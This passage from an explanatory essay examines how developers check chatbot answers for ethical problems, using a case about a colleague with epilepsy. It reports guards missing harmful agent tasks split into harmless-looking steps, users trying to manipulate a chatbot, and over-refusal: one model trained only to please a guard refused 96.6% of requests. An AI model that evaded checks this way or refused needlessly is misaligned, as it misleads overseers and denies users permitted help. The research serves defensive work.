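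The team considered making a separate model call for each rule. Staff could then see which rule an answer had broken and use a different model for each rule. But every extra call takes time and money, and the team's supplier limited the number of calls. A single call covering all the rules would be faster and cheaper, but the long instructions might lead the model to make mistakes. A dedicated model could be more accurate, but it would need many training examples and retraining whenever the rules changed.

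The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a public pilot. Early tests of the combined instructions had shown good accuracy. According to the record, false rejections were a particular concern because they would make the service less useful, while missed problems were acceptable in a closed pilot. Those priorities are reasonable for a small trial with a low risk of serious harm, but not for a service open to everyone.

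The check still uses one call to a language model. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, which the team last updated in April 2026, it looks for content such as personal information, advice on illegal activity and political rhetoric. The full rules are in a private repository. An acceptable answer produces "False | None", while "True | 3, 4" means the answer broke rules 3 and 4. Staff can see which rules an answer broke without paying for a separate call for each rule. A different check examines the user's question for attempts to manipulate the chatbot.

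DSIT's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, adds that the output check covers tone, quality and any advice the answer might give. The chatbot is meant to explain official guidance, not to give advice, so it would probably decline the question about the colleague with epilepsy. The output check would then never have to weigh his privacy against other people's safety.

The government hasn't published a false-approval or false-rejection rate for the output check. The closest figures come from the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). In two pilots, users made 508 attempts to manipulate the chatbot into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and the safeguards stopped all of them. The post doesn't give separate results for the check on questions and the check on answers, so few of the attempts may have reached the output check.

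The chatbot answered 88% of the questions that fell within its scope. If blocked answers count as unanswered, the output check withheld answers to at most 12% of those questions, and probably far fewer, because missing guidance and unclear questions also leave users without an answer. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users liked a version that displayed the text as the model wrote it, but the team would have to redesign some safeguards to offer it.

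### Harmless text that looks harmful

Rule checks work best when the text itself does the harm, as with a threat or a stranger's home address. They are less reliable when a harmless answer contains the same words as a harmful one. For example, an answer might quote a manager's demand to know who has epilepsy, then explain why the user can refuse. A short story might have a character reveal a colleague's illness.

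The epilepsy rule covers only real people, so it already exempts fiction. A developer could exempt quotation by adding that an answer may repeat prohibited advice to criticise it. But a blanket exemption for stories or quotations would be a mistake, because a working bomb recipe is just as dangerous in either.

Answers about medicine and history cause similar problems. Cruder filters block any text that contains a listed word. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that such lists suppressed writing by sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts. Guard models can consider the surrounding text, but they still make mistakes of this kind.

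*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service on material from Wikipedia, which rarely contains anything the service should block. The service flagged 2.4% of it. It most often flagged sensitive topics in Chinese history and politics, such as the one-child policy and a peasant rebellion, and "violence" was the most common reason.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested a guard called Arbiter, which reasons before giving a verdict, on XSTest. This set includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The table compares its rate of needless blocking with others:

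| Checker | Harmless text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | Questions with alarming words | 4.80% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Wikipedia material | 2.4% |
| PGuard | Questions from real users | 3.69% to 5.05% |
| PGuard | Answers to real users | 2.32% to 2.80% |

The rates can't be used to rank the checkers because they were measured on different texts. Arbiter's rate is fairly low for questions chosen to mislead it. PGuard's rates on real traffic are more useful to a developer. At a rate of 2.5%, a service that sends 100,000 harmless answers a day would withhold 2,500 of them. The Wikipedia results suggest that such mistakes cluster around certain subjects, so someone who often asks about illness or political violence could have far more than 2.5% of their harmless answers withheld.

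### Harm by omission

Most rules prohibit certain content, so checking an answer against them won't catch a harmful omission. Suppose a user asks what to do if a colleague has a seizure, and the draft explains how to cushion his head but not when to call an ambulance. Every sentence in the draft is acceptable, but the colleague could die if the user doesn't know when to call for help.

A developer can write rules that require content, for instance that any answer about first aid for seizures must say when to call an ambulance. This works for omissions that someone has foreseen. Omissions are also a problem for researchers who build guards for agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), these guards usually look for forbidden actions, for example passing a secret key to a service that shouldn't have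 it. An agent can fail to do something it was obliged to do without taking any such action.

A model trained only to pass a rule check can learn to refuse too often, as an experiment by the Qwen team shows. The team trained a small model only to satisfy Qwen3Guard. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, WildGuard rated all of the model's answers safe, but the model refused 96.6% of the time. A version that the team also rewarded for being helpful refused only 5.3% of the time, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of its answers safe. A second judge rated only 86.5% of them safe, so the extra helpfulness may have made some answers less safe. Still, most of the first model's refusals were evidently unnecessary, and Qwen3Guard's check did not penalize them.

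### Acceptable parts, unacceptable advice

A draft can also spread prohibited advice over several harmless sentences:

> Managers can arrange first-aid cover. It's best to email yours today. A useful email gives the person's name, medical condition and working hours.

Each of the three sentences would be acceptable in a staff handbook, but as a reply to this user they amount to an instruction to disclose the colleague's epilepsy. A checker that tested each claim separately would probably approve all three, so the ethical check needs to cover the whole draft together with the question.

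A weak guard may miss harm even when it reads the whole text. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful computer tasks into steps that each looked harmless. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks when it saw only the first step. When the guards saw all the steps together, the best one, an older version of Llama Guard, flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The larger versions of Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, which suggests that the problem was the training examples, not model size. These were tasks for agents, and short advice may be easier to judge.

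Some bad advice doesn't break any rule, even when the checker reads all of it. A draft could tell the user to say nothing to the colleague, avoid working alone with him and stop inviting him to team events in case he has a seizure. This advice keeps his epilepsy secret and contains no insult or threat, so it complies with the epilepsy rule. A developer could add a rule against excluding people because of an illness, but the next draft might be unkind in a way nobody thought to prohibit.

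## Judging moral questions that rules do not settle

A policy can leave a moral question open by not covering it, just as the epilepsy rule did not cover the draft that told the user to avoid his colleague. It can also permit two opposite pieces of advice without specifying which is better.

Suppose the user adds that the colleague now works night shifts alone and had a seizure at home last week. He made the user promise to tell nobody, because he needs the job. The generator writes:

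> You promised, so you can't tell anyone. He knows the risk and it's his decision. Don't bring it up again.

This complies with the epilepsy rule because it reveals nothing. A draft that recommended telling the manager could also comply, because the danger exception allows that advice if the user speaks to the colleague first. The exception doesn't specify when an answer should give that advice, so the checker has to judge the advice without help from the rule.

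### Four steps

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities. A checker could use them as steps:

| Step | The night-shift case |
|---|---|
| Find the morally relevant facts | He had a seizure last week, he works alone, he needs the job, and the user made him a promise. |
| Turn them into considerations | Breaking the promise would betray his trust and might cost him his income. A seizure with nobody nearby could kill him. He is an adult and may take risks with his own life. |
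| Weigh the considerations | Is the danger serious enough to outweigh the promise, his income and his right to decide? |
| See whether the advice fits | The promise rules out telling other people. It doesn't rule out talking to him. |

Competent people could disagree about the third step, but the draft fails at the fourth step either way. A user who keeps the promise can still ask the colleague to request a day shift or carry an alarm. So the checker can reject "Don't bring it up again" without deciding whether the user should ever tell the manager.

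The first step includes noticing which facts are missing. The draft asserts that the colleague knows the risk, but the user never said so. The user also didn't say whether the colleague operates machinery at night. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a framework by Kilov and colleagues that tests how well models recognise such gaps, identify relevant features and weight them.

### Judging the verdict or the reasoning

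The simplest checker would decide what the user should do and reject any draft that recommended something else. Most research has tested models in a similar way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios.

A checker like this would reject a thoughtful defence of the other option and approve a draft that reached the favoured option for a terrible reason, such as "Tell the manager, because sick people are a burden on the team." A checker that judged the reasoning could avoid both mistakes, but it might approve fine-sounding reasoning that has little to do with the advice.

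In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A language model sorted the more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal principles (stage 6). It placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Most models' stated reasons matched their chosen actions fairly well, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave reasons from a high stage for actions the researchers classed as lower-stage.

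Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance. It is hard to conclude this from their results. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a man could steal the drug on principle or because he fears his wife's family, so it isn't clear that an action has a stage at all. But if nearly every answer appeals to high principles such as dignity and universal rights, those appeals can't help a checker separate good answers from bad ones.

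### Criteria written by experts

*MoReBench* avoids this problem by scoring answers against criteria specific to each dilemma. An expert writes at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviews them. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and one that does the reverse scores 0.

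In one dilemma, a team is close to a Himalayan summit where it could collect valuable medical data, but a climber called Alex shows early signs of altitude sickness. The 20 criteria include these:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains that turning back could delay a treatment that might save lives | +3 |
| Considers that other climbers may also be in danger | +3 |
| Considers the loss of grant funding | +2 |
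| States a clear conclusion | +3 |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya, the team's physiologist | −3 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 51. An answer that handled everything else perfectly but recommended leaving Alex behind would lose only 3 of the 51 points and score 94. A blunt answer such as "Turn back now, because Alex is confused and nobody could rescue him up here" might satisfy only the two criteria about stating and justifying a conclusion, and avoid the two negative ones. It would then earn 12 of the 51 points and score 24, even though most people would rather climb with the adviser who gave it.

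This matters less when researchers compare models over hundreds of dilemmas. In a release check, though, one critically detrimental fault should be enough to reject a draft, whatever its total score.

The final answers of 14 models from 2025 scored between 63.4 and 77.6. On average, they met 85% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 65% of those about explaining how the considerations interact. The two lowest scores came from Claude models, whose answers were little more than half as long as the next shortest, so the scores may partly reflect how much an answer of a given length can cover.

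The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B, an inexpensive open model, to mark the answers. It had an F1 of 77.2 against one expert's marks, while a second expert had 74.9 against the same marks. Models can therefore apply a list of criteria about as consistently as experts do. But no expert has written a list for the question a user has just asked, so a checker would have to write its own.

### Criteria written by models

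Zhu and Lazar tested whether models can do this. They argue that an open-ended answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because a sensible answer doesn't mention every consideration. They had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Experts' criteria captured by the model's list (%) | Score of the model's own answer |
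|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The first three, which were leading models when they came out, captured 83.6% to 89.0%. The other four, small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), captured nearly as much. Llama 3.1 8B captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's own answers scored 18 points lower.

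Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. That may be right, but a long list of general concerns, such as safety, trust and honesty, would also match many criteria in almost any dilemma. The judge only had to decide whether the two lists made the same underlying moral point. Scoring each list against the experts' criteria for a different dilemma would help show which explanation is correct. A developer couldn't use this measure to choose a judge, because the scores of the strong and weak models overlap. The scores for open-ended answers separate the two groups by nearly 10 points.

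Considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the experts listed by 2.26 to 1. Nearly half of the models' additions were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of this may not count as moral content. Models more often raised deception, while experts more often raised effects on careers, money or reputation.

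They also argue that many of the experts' criteria were badly written. *MoReBench* told its experts to include only points that most good answers would make. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of the 11,450 criteria as breaking this instruction and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Average scores rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The climbing dilemma suggests that the complaint is fair. One criterion rewards an answer for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the dilemma describes Alex as the most reliable, so an accurate answer could lose marks.

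Still, easier criteria raise every model's score, and all 13 models gained between 17 and 21 points after the rewrite. The small Gemma 3 4B then scored 89.0, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.5 9B had beaten GPT-5.4 even before the rewrite. Either some small models are surprisingly good at moral analysis, or neither version of the test measures what strong models do better.

The rewrite weakens the claim that models are bad at moral reasoning, as do the scores of the experts who argued for opposite conclusions in 30 of the *MoReBench* dilemmas. Under the original criteria, the two sets of arguments averaged the equivalent of 53 and 55 out of 100, compared with at least 63.4 for the models' final answers on a larger set of dilemmas. The experts wrote only about 500 words each time, though, so they had less room than most of the models to make every point. Still, high scores don't establish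 that models reason well. Zhu and Lazar concede that criteria of this kind don't test whether a recommendation is coherent with the argument for it, which is where the night-shift draft failed.

### Listing the considerations before reading the draft

If the original scores are a fair measure, a model used as a checker might miss a quarter or more of what experts consider important. It might also miss the same things as the model that wrote the answer. A developer could pay experts to write criteria for common kinds of question, but that would be expensive, and the criteria wouldn't cover unusual questions.

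If Zhu and Lazar are right, the checker already has most of the knowledge it needs, and the developer has to get the checker to use it. The checker could list the moral considerations in the user's message before it sees the draft, and then compare the draft with that list.

Another experiment in *MoReBench* supports doing it in that order. The researchers replaced three models' own reasoning about 30 dilemmas with an expert's argument. The models changed their choice 81% to 92% of the time when the argument supported the other option, compared with 1% to 10% when it supported the option they had already chosen. Both options were defensible, so changing wasn't necessarily a mistake. An argument in someone else's draft may also influence a model less than one inserted into its own reasoning. Still, a checker that reads a well-written argument first may simply adopt it.

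A draft shouldn't have to cover every item on the list. An omission should count against it only if the missing item could change the advice. Otherwise the checker would reject good answers for being short.

### Details that should not matter

A checker's moral judgement should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested this by putting short passages before moral questions. The passages were pleasant (a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell).

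In the test closest to a checker's job, models judged whether other people's everyday behaviour was good, acceptable or wrong. Giving Gemma 3 4B an unpleasant passage raised the probability of "wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with giving it no passage, and by 53 points compared with giving it a neutral one.

In another test, models chose between two actions, one of which was clearly right. Adding unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the right one. But no model did more than 9 points worse with unpleasant passages than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop probably came from adding text, whatever its tone. The drop still matters to developers because real messages contain a lot of extra text.

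Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Most of the models in the study were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1. The problem may therefore be most serious for developers who choose a small model as the judge to save money.

Shaw and colleagues suggest separating fact-gathering from the decision and cutting the prompt to the core facts. One model could extract the facts from the user's message, so that the model judging the question never sees irrelevant details such as a bad commute. But the first model must then decide what is relevant. If a user who has been told a secret writes "I haven't slept since he told me," that could be background, or it could be a reason for the user to confide in someone else.

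People sometimes disagree about which details are relevant to a moral question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test that varies the consequences of breaking a moral rule, the vividness of the suffering this would relieve, and how close the people involved are to each other. Nearly everyone thinks consequences can matter, but ethicists have long disagreed about whether someone may break a rule for a friend and not for a stranger.

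The wording of the checker's question can also matter. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip when the researchers reworded the question. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that both biases come from turning a model into a chatbot.

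If a checker has the same bias towards "no", it will wrongly reject some drafts when asked "Is this draft acceptable?" and wrongly approve some when asked "Is anything wrong with this draft?" A developer can detect this by asking both questions about the same drafts. The preference for inaction is harder to detect, and it would favour the night-shift draft, which tells the user to do nothing. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

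A service that works in several languages has a further problem, because its checker could approve a draft in one language and reject its translation. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. Most models endorsed the restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The most extreme was GPT-3.5, now very old, whose average endorsement on a five-point scale was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

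### When people disagree

A perfectly stable checker would still have to be stable around somebody's judgement. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares how different groups rated models' answers:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive |
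| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive |
| Ages 51 to 60 | Younger participants | 40.6% less helpful |

The figures come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating. The gaps may look smaller on the rating scale. The ratings are also more about tone and helpfulness than moral soundness. But developers often train and test checkers on ratings like these, and the results will depend partly on which raters they recruit.

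Developers often reduce several people's ratings to one label by taking the majority view. Suppose 100 people rate a draft that says anyone with epilepsy has a duty to warn their colleagues. Ninety accept it, and the ten who reject it include everyone in the group who has epilepsy. The label is "acceptable", just as it would be if all 100 had agreed. A checker trained on that label cannot learn from it that the people most affected objected. If the checker rejects the draft in a test that uses the same label, its answer counts as an error.

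Keeping the individual ratings, with some information about who gave them, would preserve disagreement among raters. According to *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), the DICES dataset records raters' gender, race, age and education, although it doesn't represent all groups evenly.

Some disagreement is about what an answer means rather than whether it is right. Samway and colleagues had two people read 100 of the models' answers and mark how strongly each one endorsed restricting a right. Their marks matched on 56 answers and were within one point of each other on 95. Clearer instructions might reduce that kind of disagreement, but they wouldn't settle moral questions such as whether a promise outweighs a danger to someone's life.

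### One standard, several frameworks or a person

A company could choose one standard and publish it. For the night-shift case, the standard might allow someone to break a promise to keep an illness secret if keeping it would endanger other people, but not if it would endanger only the person who asked for secrecy. The checker would then reject advice to tell the manager. Users could read the standard, predict its effects and criticise it.

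Such a standard is easy to apply. Samway and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction to defend either individual rights or government authority shifted models' judgements substantially. This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the sentence. If the standard put keeping a promise before saving a life, for example, the service would withhold advice that users with the opposite view think is right. As with any rule, cases will eventually arise that the standard doesn't cover.

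Alternatively, the checker could examine a draft from several moral frameworks. *MoReBench* includes a further 150 examples with criteria for five of these frameworks. The last column gives the average score of 14 models when they had to use each framework.

| Framework | Basis for judging an action | Likely emphasis in the night-shift case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Duties that hold regardless of the outcome | The promise and his right to decide | 77.4 |
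| Act utilitarianism | The best total outcome for everyone affected | The chance of death against the chance of losing his job | 76.0 |
| Virtue ethics | What a person of good character would do | Being loyal, but brave enough to raise it again | 73.5 |
| Scanlon's contractualism | Principles that nobody could reasonably reject | Who would have the strongest complaint | 73.1 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | Rules that self-interested people would agree to | Everyone's interest in being able to confide in others | 68.8 |

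A developer then has to combine the results. If a draft needs approval under all five frameworks, the checker will block most advice on controversial questions. The result of a majority vote depends on which frameworks are included, and here theories of agreement would get two of the five votes. The checker could instead treat disagreement among the frameworks as a sign that the answer should present both options. The user would then get a fairer answer but perhaps no recommendation. Five separate assessments also cost about five times as much as one.

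Five judges that each use one framework may also be worse than one judge that can use all of them. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested six OpenAI models on 100 scenarios with agreed answers. When the models reasoned in set steps, they were right 60.8% of the time if they could use any framework and 53.4% if they were limited to one. Without the steps, accuracy was about 54% either way. The 53.4% figure is an average across frameworks tested separately, so a panel that combined their verdicts might do better.

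Reasoning that mixes ethical frameworks can be harder to follow, since a model may switch between them for a good reason without stating it. In a larger test, three models changed their main framework between more than half of their consecutive steps. An automated scorer found little explicit justification for most of these switches, but human annotators who examined a sample judged 94% of them logical.

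Finally, the service could refer hard cases to a person. If it produced 100,000 answers a day and referred 1% of them, staff would have 1,000 to review, which would take about 83 hours a day at five minutes each. A user who needs to decide before tonight's shift may not be able to wait. Reviewers also disagree, so the verdict may depend on who reviews the answer.

Referring this case would let a stranger read about the epilepsy that the colleague asked the user to keep secret. Users may also trust the result too much. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications that they believed a human had written, whether or not a human had.

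## Checking the logic of a moral argument

An argument for a moral conclusion can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion can be acceptable or unacceptable. All four combinations can occur in advice about the colleague with epilepsy:

| | Acceptable conclusion | Unacceptable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | You must not reveal a colleague's illness without his agreement. He hasn't agreed. So you must not reveal it. | Anyone who might fall ill at work should lose their job. He might fall ill at work. So he should lose his job. |
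| **Invalid** | He has epilepsy. So you should ask him privately how you can help. | He has epilepsy. So you must report him to the manager. |

A checker that tested only the logic would approve the argument for dismissing him and reject the suggestion to ask how to help. Testing only the conclusion would get both right, but would also approve bad reasoning that happened to end in good advice.

The verdict on an argument's logic can still help with the verdict on its ethics. If a valid argument has an unacceptable conclusion, at least one premise must be unacceptable too. In the argument for dismissing the colleague, it is true that he might fall ill at work, so the fault must lie in the rule about who should lose their job. The checker can then name that rule in its comments. If an argument is invalid, the checker can't infer that a premise is at fault, because the premises may all be true.

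### Facts and duties

Both invalid arguments in the table go from a fact to a "should" or a "must". In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality switched from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Many philosophers take his point to be that facts alone never entail a duty. Two people can agree on every fact about the colleague, his job and the company, and still disagree about whether the user must report him, without either contradicting themselves.

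The epilepsy draft is missing a premise just before "you must report him". That premise has to contain a "must" or "ought" of its own, such as a rule that employees must report any colleague who could have a seizure at work. Adding facts alone would not be enough. If the draft said that the staff handbook requires a report, it would still need the premise that the user ought to do what the handbook requires.

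A checker can look for a moral "must" that appears in the conclusion but in none of the premises. Such an argument probably relies on an unstated moral rule, which the ethical check should examine.

The test also has to consider what a premise means, though, not just which words it contains. "Reporting him would be cruel, so you shouldn't" has a moral premise, because "cruel" expresses a judgement. It is harder to tell whether a promise supplies a moral premise. The draft about the night shifts said, "You promised, so you can't tell anyone." In 1964 the philosopher John Searle argued that the fact that someone promised is enough to establish a duty, because promising means taking on an obligation. Even if he was right, the draft needs another premise, that nothing in this case outweighs the promise.

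### Obligation, permission and prohibition

A solver that treats "you must tell the manager" and "you may keep quiet" as two unrelated statements won't notice that they conflict. Deontic logic, which dates from a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, adds symbols for obligation (O) and permission (P). If A stands for "you tell the manager" and ¬ means "not", the basic statements are:

| In English | In symbols | Equivalent to |
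|---|---|---|
| You must tell the manager. | OA | ¬P¬A |
| You may tell the manager. | PA | ¬O¬A |
| You must not tell the manager. | O¬A | ¬PA |
| You don't have to tell the manager. | ¬OA | P¬A |

A system therefore needs only one of the two symbols and can define everything else from it. For example, an act is permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it.

Standard deontic logic interprets these statements in terms of ideal situations, in which everyone does what they should. An act is obligatory if people perform it in every ideal situation, permitted if they perform it in at least one, and prohibited if they perform it in none. So as long as there is at least one ideal situation, every obligatory act is also permitted.

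That condition rules out moral dilemmas. Suppose a draft about the night shifts says that the user must tell the manager (OA), because the colleague could die, and must not tell the manager (O¬A), because of the promise. OA implies PA, and O¬A is equivalent to ¬PA, so a solver would report a contradiction, although many people would find the draft an honest description of a hard choice. A translator could avoid the contradiction by using "you have a reason to" for duties that something else might outweigh, and keeping O for the final recommendation.

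### Two paradoxes about "or"

Alf Ross published the best-known problem with this logic in 1941. "You must post the letter" formally implies "you must post the letter or burn it". You post the letter in every ideal situation, so "you post it or burn it" is also true in every ideal situation. But anyone who received the second instruction would think burning the letter was allowed.

A strict checker could approve bad advice even when its proof is correct. If the policy is "You must keep his diagnosis private", the solver can prove "You must keep his diagnosis private or email it to the whole team."

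The free-choice paradox leads to false rejections. If a policy says "You may tell the manager or the company nurse", most readers will conclude that they may tell the nurse. This doesn't follow in standard deontic logic, where the policy guarantees only that you tell one of the two in some ideal situation, and that person might always be the manager. A strict checker would therefore not confirm a draft that said "You may tell the nurse."

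If a developer added a rule to the standard logic that "you may do A or B" implies "you may do A" and "you may do B", any single permission would imply permission to do everything. For example, "you may tell the nurse" already implies "you may tell the nurse or post the diagnosis online" in that logic. With the extra rule, it would also imply "you may post the diagnosis online".

A safer approach is to translate "you may tell the manager or the nurse" as two separate permissions. The translator still has to read the context, because "You may tell the manager or the nurse, but I forget which" grants only one.

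### How well models follow these patterns

A model judge avoids the solver's rigid rules, but it may also have trouble reasoning about obligations. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 640 short inferences about duties and permissions, in 11 patterns. Some agreed with common sense, some contradicted it and others used made-up words. They also wrote 480 similar inferences about what is certain or possible, and 960 two-premise arguments, half of them about duties.

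For the paradoxes, the team counted the intuitive answer as correct, not the one from standard deontic logic. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the patterns when the models answered immediately and saw no examples.

| Inference | Should the model accept it? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must do A, so may do A | Yes | 57 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 68 |
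| Not permitted to do A, so not obliged to do A | Yes | 100 | 82 | 100 | 87 | 93 |
| Not permitted to do A, so must not do A | Yes | 72 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 67 |
| May do A, so must do A | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| May do A or B, so may do A (free choice) | Yes | 90 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| May do A, so may do A or B | No | 57 | 47 | 0 | 27 | 100 |
| Must do A, so must do A or B (Ross) | No | 40 | 50 | 10 | 53 | 68 |

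The table here swaps the scores that the paper's appendix gives for the two "may do A or B" patterns, on the assumption that the appendix's column headings are mixed up. The paper's discussion and one of its examples contradict the scores as printed.

The top two rows are logically the same inference, since negating and swapping the two statements in either one gives the other. Yet GPT-4o accepted one 57% of the time and the other 100% of the time.

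Flaws in the test may account for some of these errors. Ozeki and colleagues expressed permission in five ways, including "you can choose to". GPT-4o's answer rejected the inference from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health" on the grounds that a choice implies the freedom not to, which is a sensible reading of English. If the five wordings were equally common, however, this one could explain at most 20 of the 43 percentage points GPT-4o lost.

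Llama 3.3 70B accepted Ross's inference 90% of the time. A developer who used it to double-check a solver would gain little here, because both would usually approve the same bad advice.

Giving GPT-4o one solved example of each pattern raised its overall score from 84% to 97% and its score on Ross's inference from 40% to 100%. The solved example for that inference was the letter example, so the model may have just copied the pattern. Step-by-step reasoning also raised the score on Ross's inference to 100%, but lowered the score on "not permitted, so must not" from 72% to 32%.

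In the two-premise arguments, GPT-4o had particular trouble with a form that is common in advice: "If his illness endangers others, you must report it. It doesn't. So you don't have to report it." This is invalid because another rule might require a report. A checker that misses this error would approve a draft that tells the user they have no duty when only one possible reason for the duty has been ruled out.

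### Newer models and longer rules

Those five models are all old now. Newer models still make some of the same kinds of mistakes, though the evidence comes from different tasks.

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a puzzle that resembles a checker's job. The rule is that if it is sunny, the guard has to unlock the door. Four cards read "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking" and "guard leaving", and the model must choose the ones that could reveal a violation. The correct choice is "sunny" and "guard leaving". Three of nine open models got it right, and three others chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking", the two cards that repeat the words of the rule. The paper presents the puzzle as an example of an error, so these results don't show how often models fail.

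Real policies are much longer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about US taxes, immigration appeals, housing law and airline baggage fees. The best result on the hardest tax calculations was 44.4%. Having the model translate the rules into a program sometimes helped a lot. OpenAI's o3 went from 37.8% to 90.8% on hard baggage questions when it saw worked examples and wrote a program. But on hard yes-or-no tax questions, the same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score from 70.0 to 28.7. These hard sets contain only 28 to 80 cases each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

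Letting a model search the rules can also help or hurt its accuracy. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), models could look up parts of the law with software tools instead of reading all of it at once. With these tools, GPT-5.2's accuracy on hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, while that of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 34% to 11%. If a developer uses a small model to save money on the check, a search tool may not make up for the model's size.

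### Logic-Explainer and the crushed frog

Logic-Explainer applies a solver directly to moral arguments. Quan and colleagues built it to make language models' moral explanations more logically consistent. A model explains why an act is wrong, and the solver tests whether the explanation leads to a moral principle. For the statement "I crushed the frog", the system works like this:

1. A language tool labels the parts of the sentence: "I" did something, "crushed" is what happened, and "the frog" is what it happened to.
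2. GPT-3.5-turbo writes an explanation and guesses which principle the act violates. It says that crushing is compression, that compression is a pushing force, and that frogs are animals, and it guesses that the act violates the principle of care.
3. The same model translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language for logic. For instance, `animal(X) :- frog(X)` means that X is an animal if X is a frog.
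4. The solver starts from a rule that the researchers wrote in advance, `violate_care_physical(X,Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y)`. It says that an act violates care if it does physical harm and its victim is an animal. The solver works backwards from this rule, looking for facts that satisfy both conditions.
5. If the solver proves the violation that the model guessed, the explanation counts as valid. Otherwise, the system keeps the facts that were useful in the proof, asks the model for missing premises and a new guess, and tries again.

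The rule in step 4 is the moral premise that Hume's point requires, so the model only has to supply the facts that connect the act to the rule.

Quan and colleagues ran the system on 166 easy statements and 145 hard ones. The table gives the percentage of explanations that counted as valid:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, reasoning step by step | 22.9 | 10.3 |
| Logic-Explainer before any repair | 40.4 | 31.7 |
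| After one round of repair | 53.6 | 41.4 |
| After two rounds | 62.0 | 51.7 |
| After three rounds | 65.1 | 55.2 |

Between 40% and 50% of the improvement came before the solver had given any feedback, so much of it was due to better instructions. The solver was especially good at removing unnecessary premises. On the easy statements, 86.6% of the valid explanations contained some at first, and only 4.6% did after three rounds.

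### What "valid" meant

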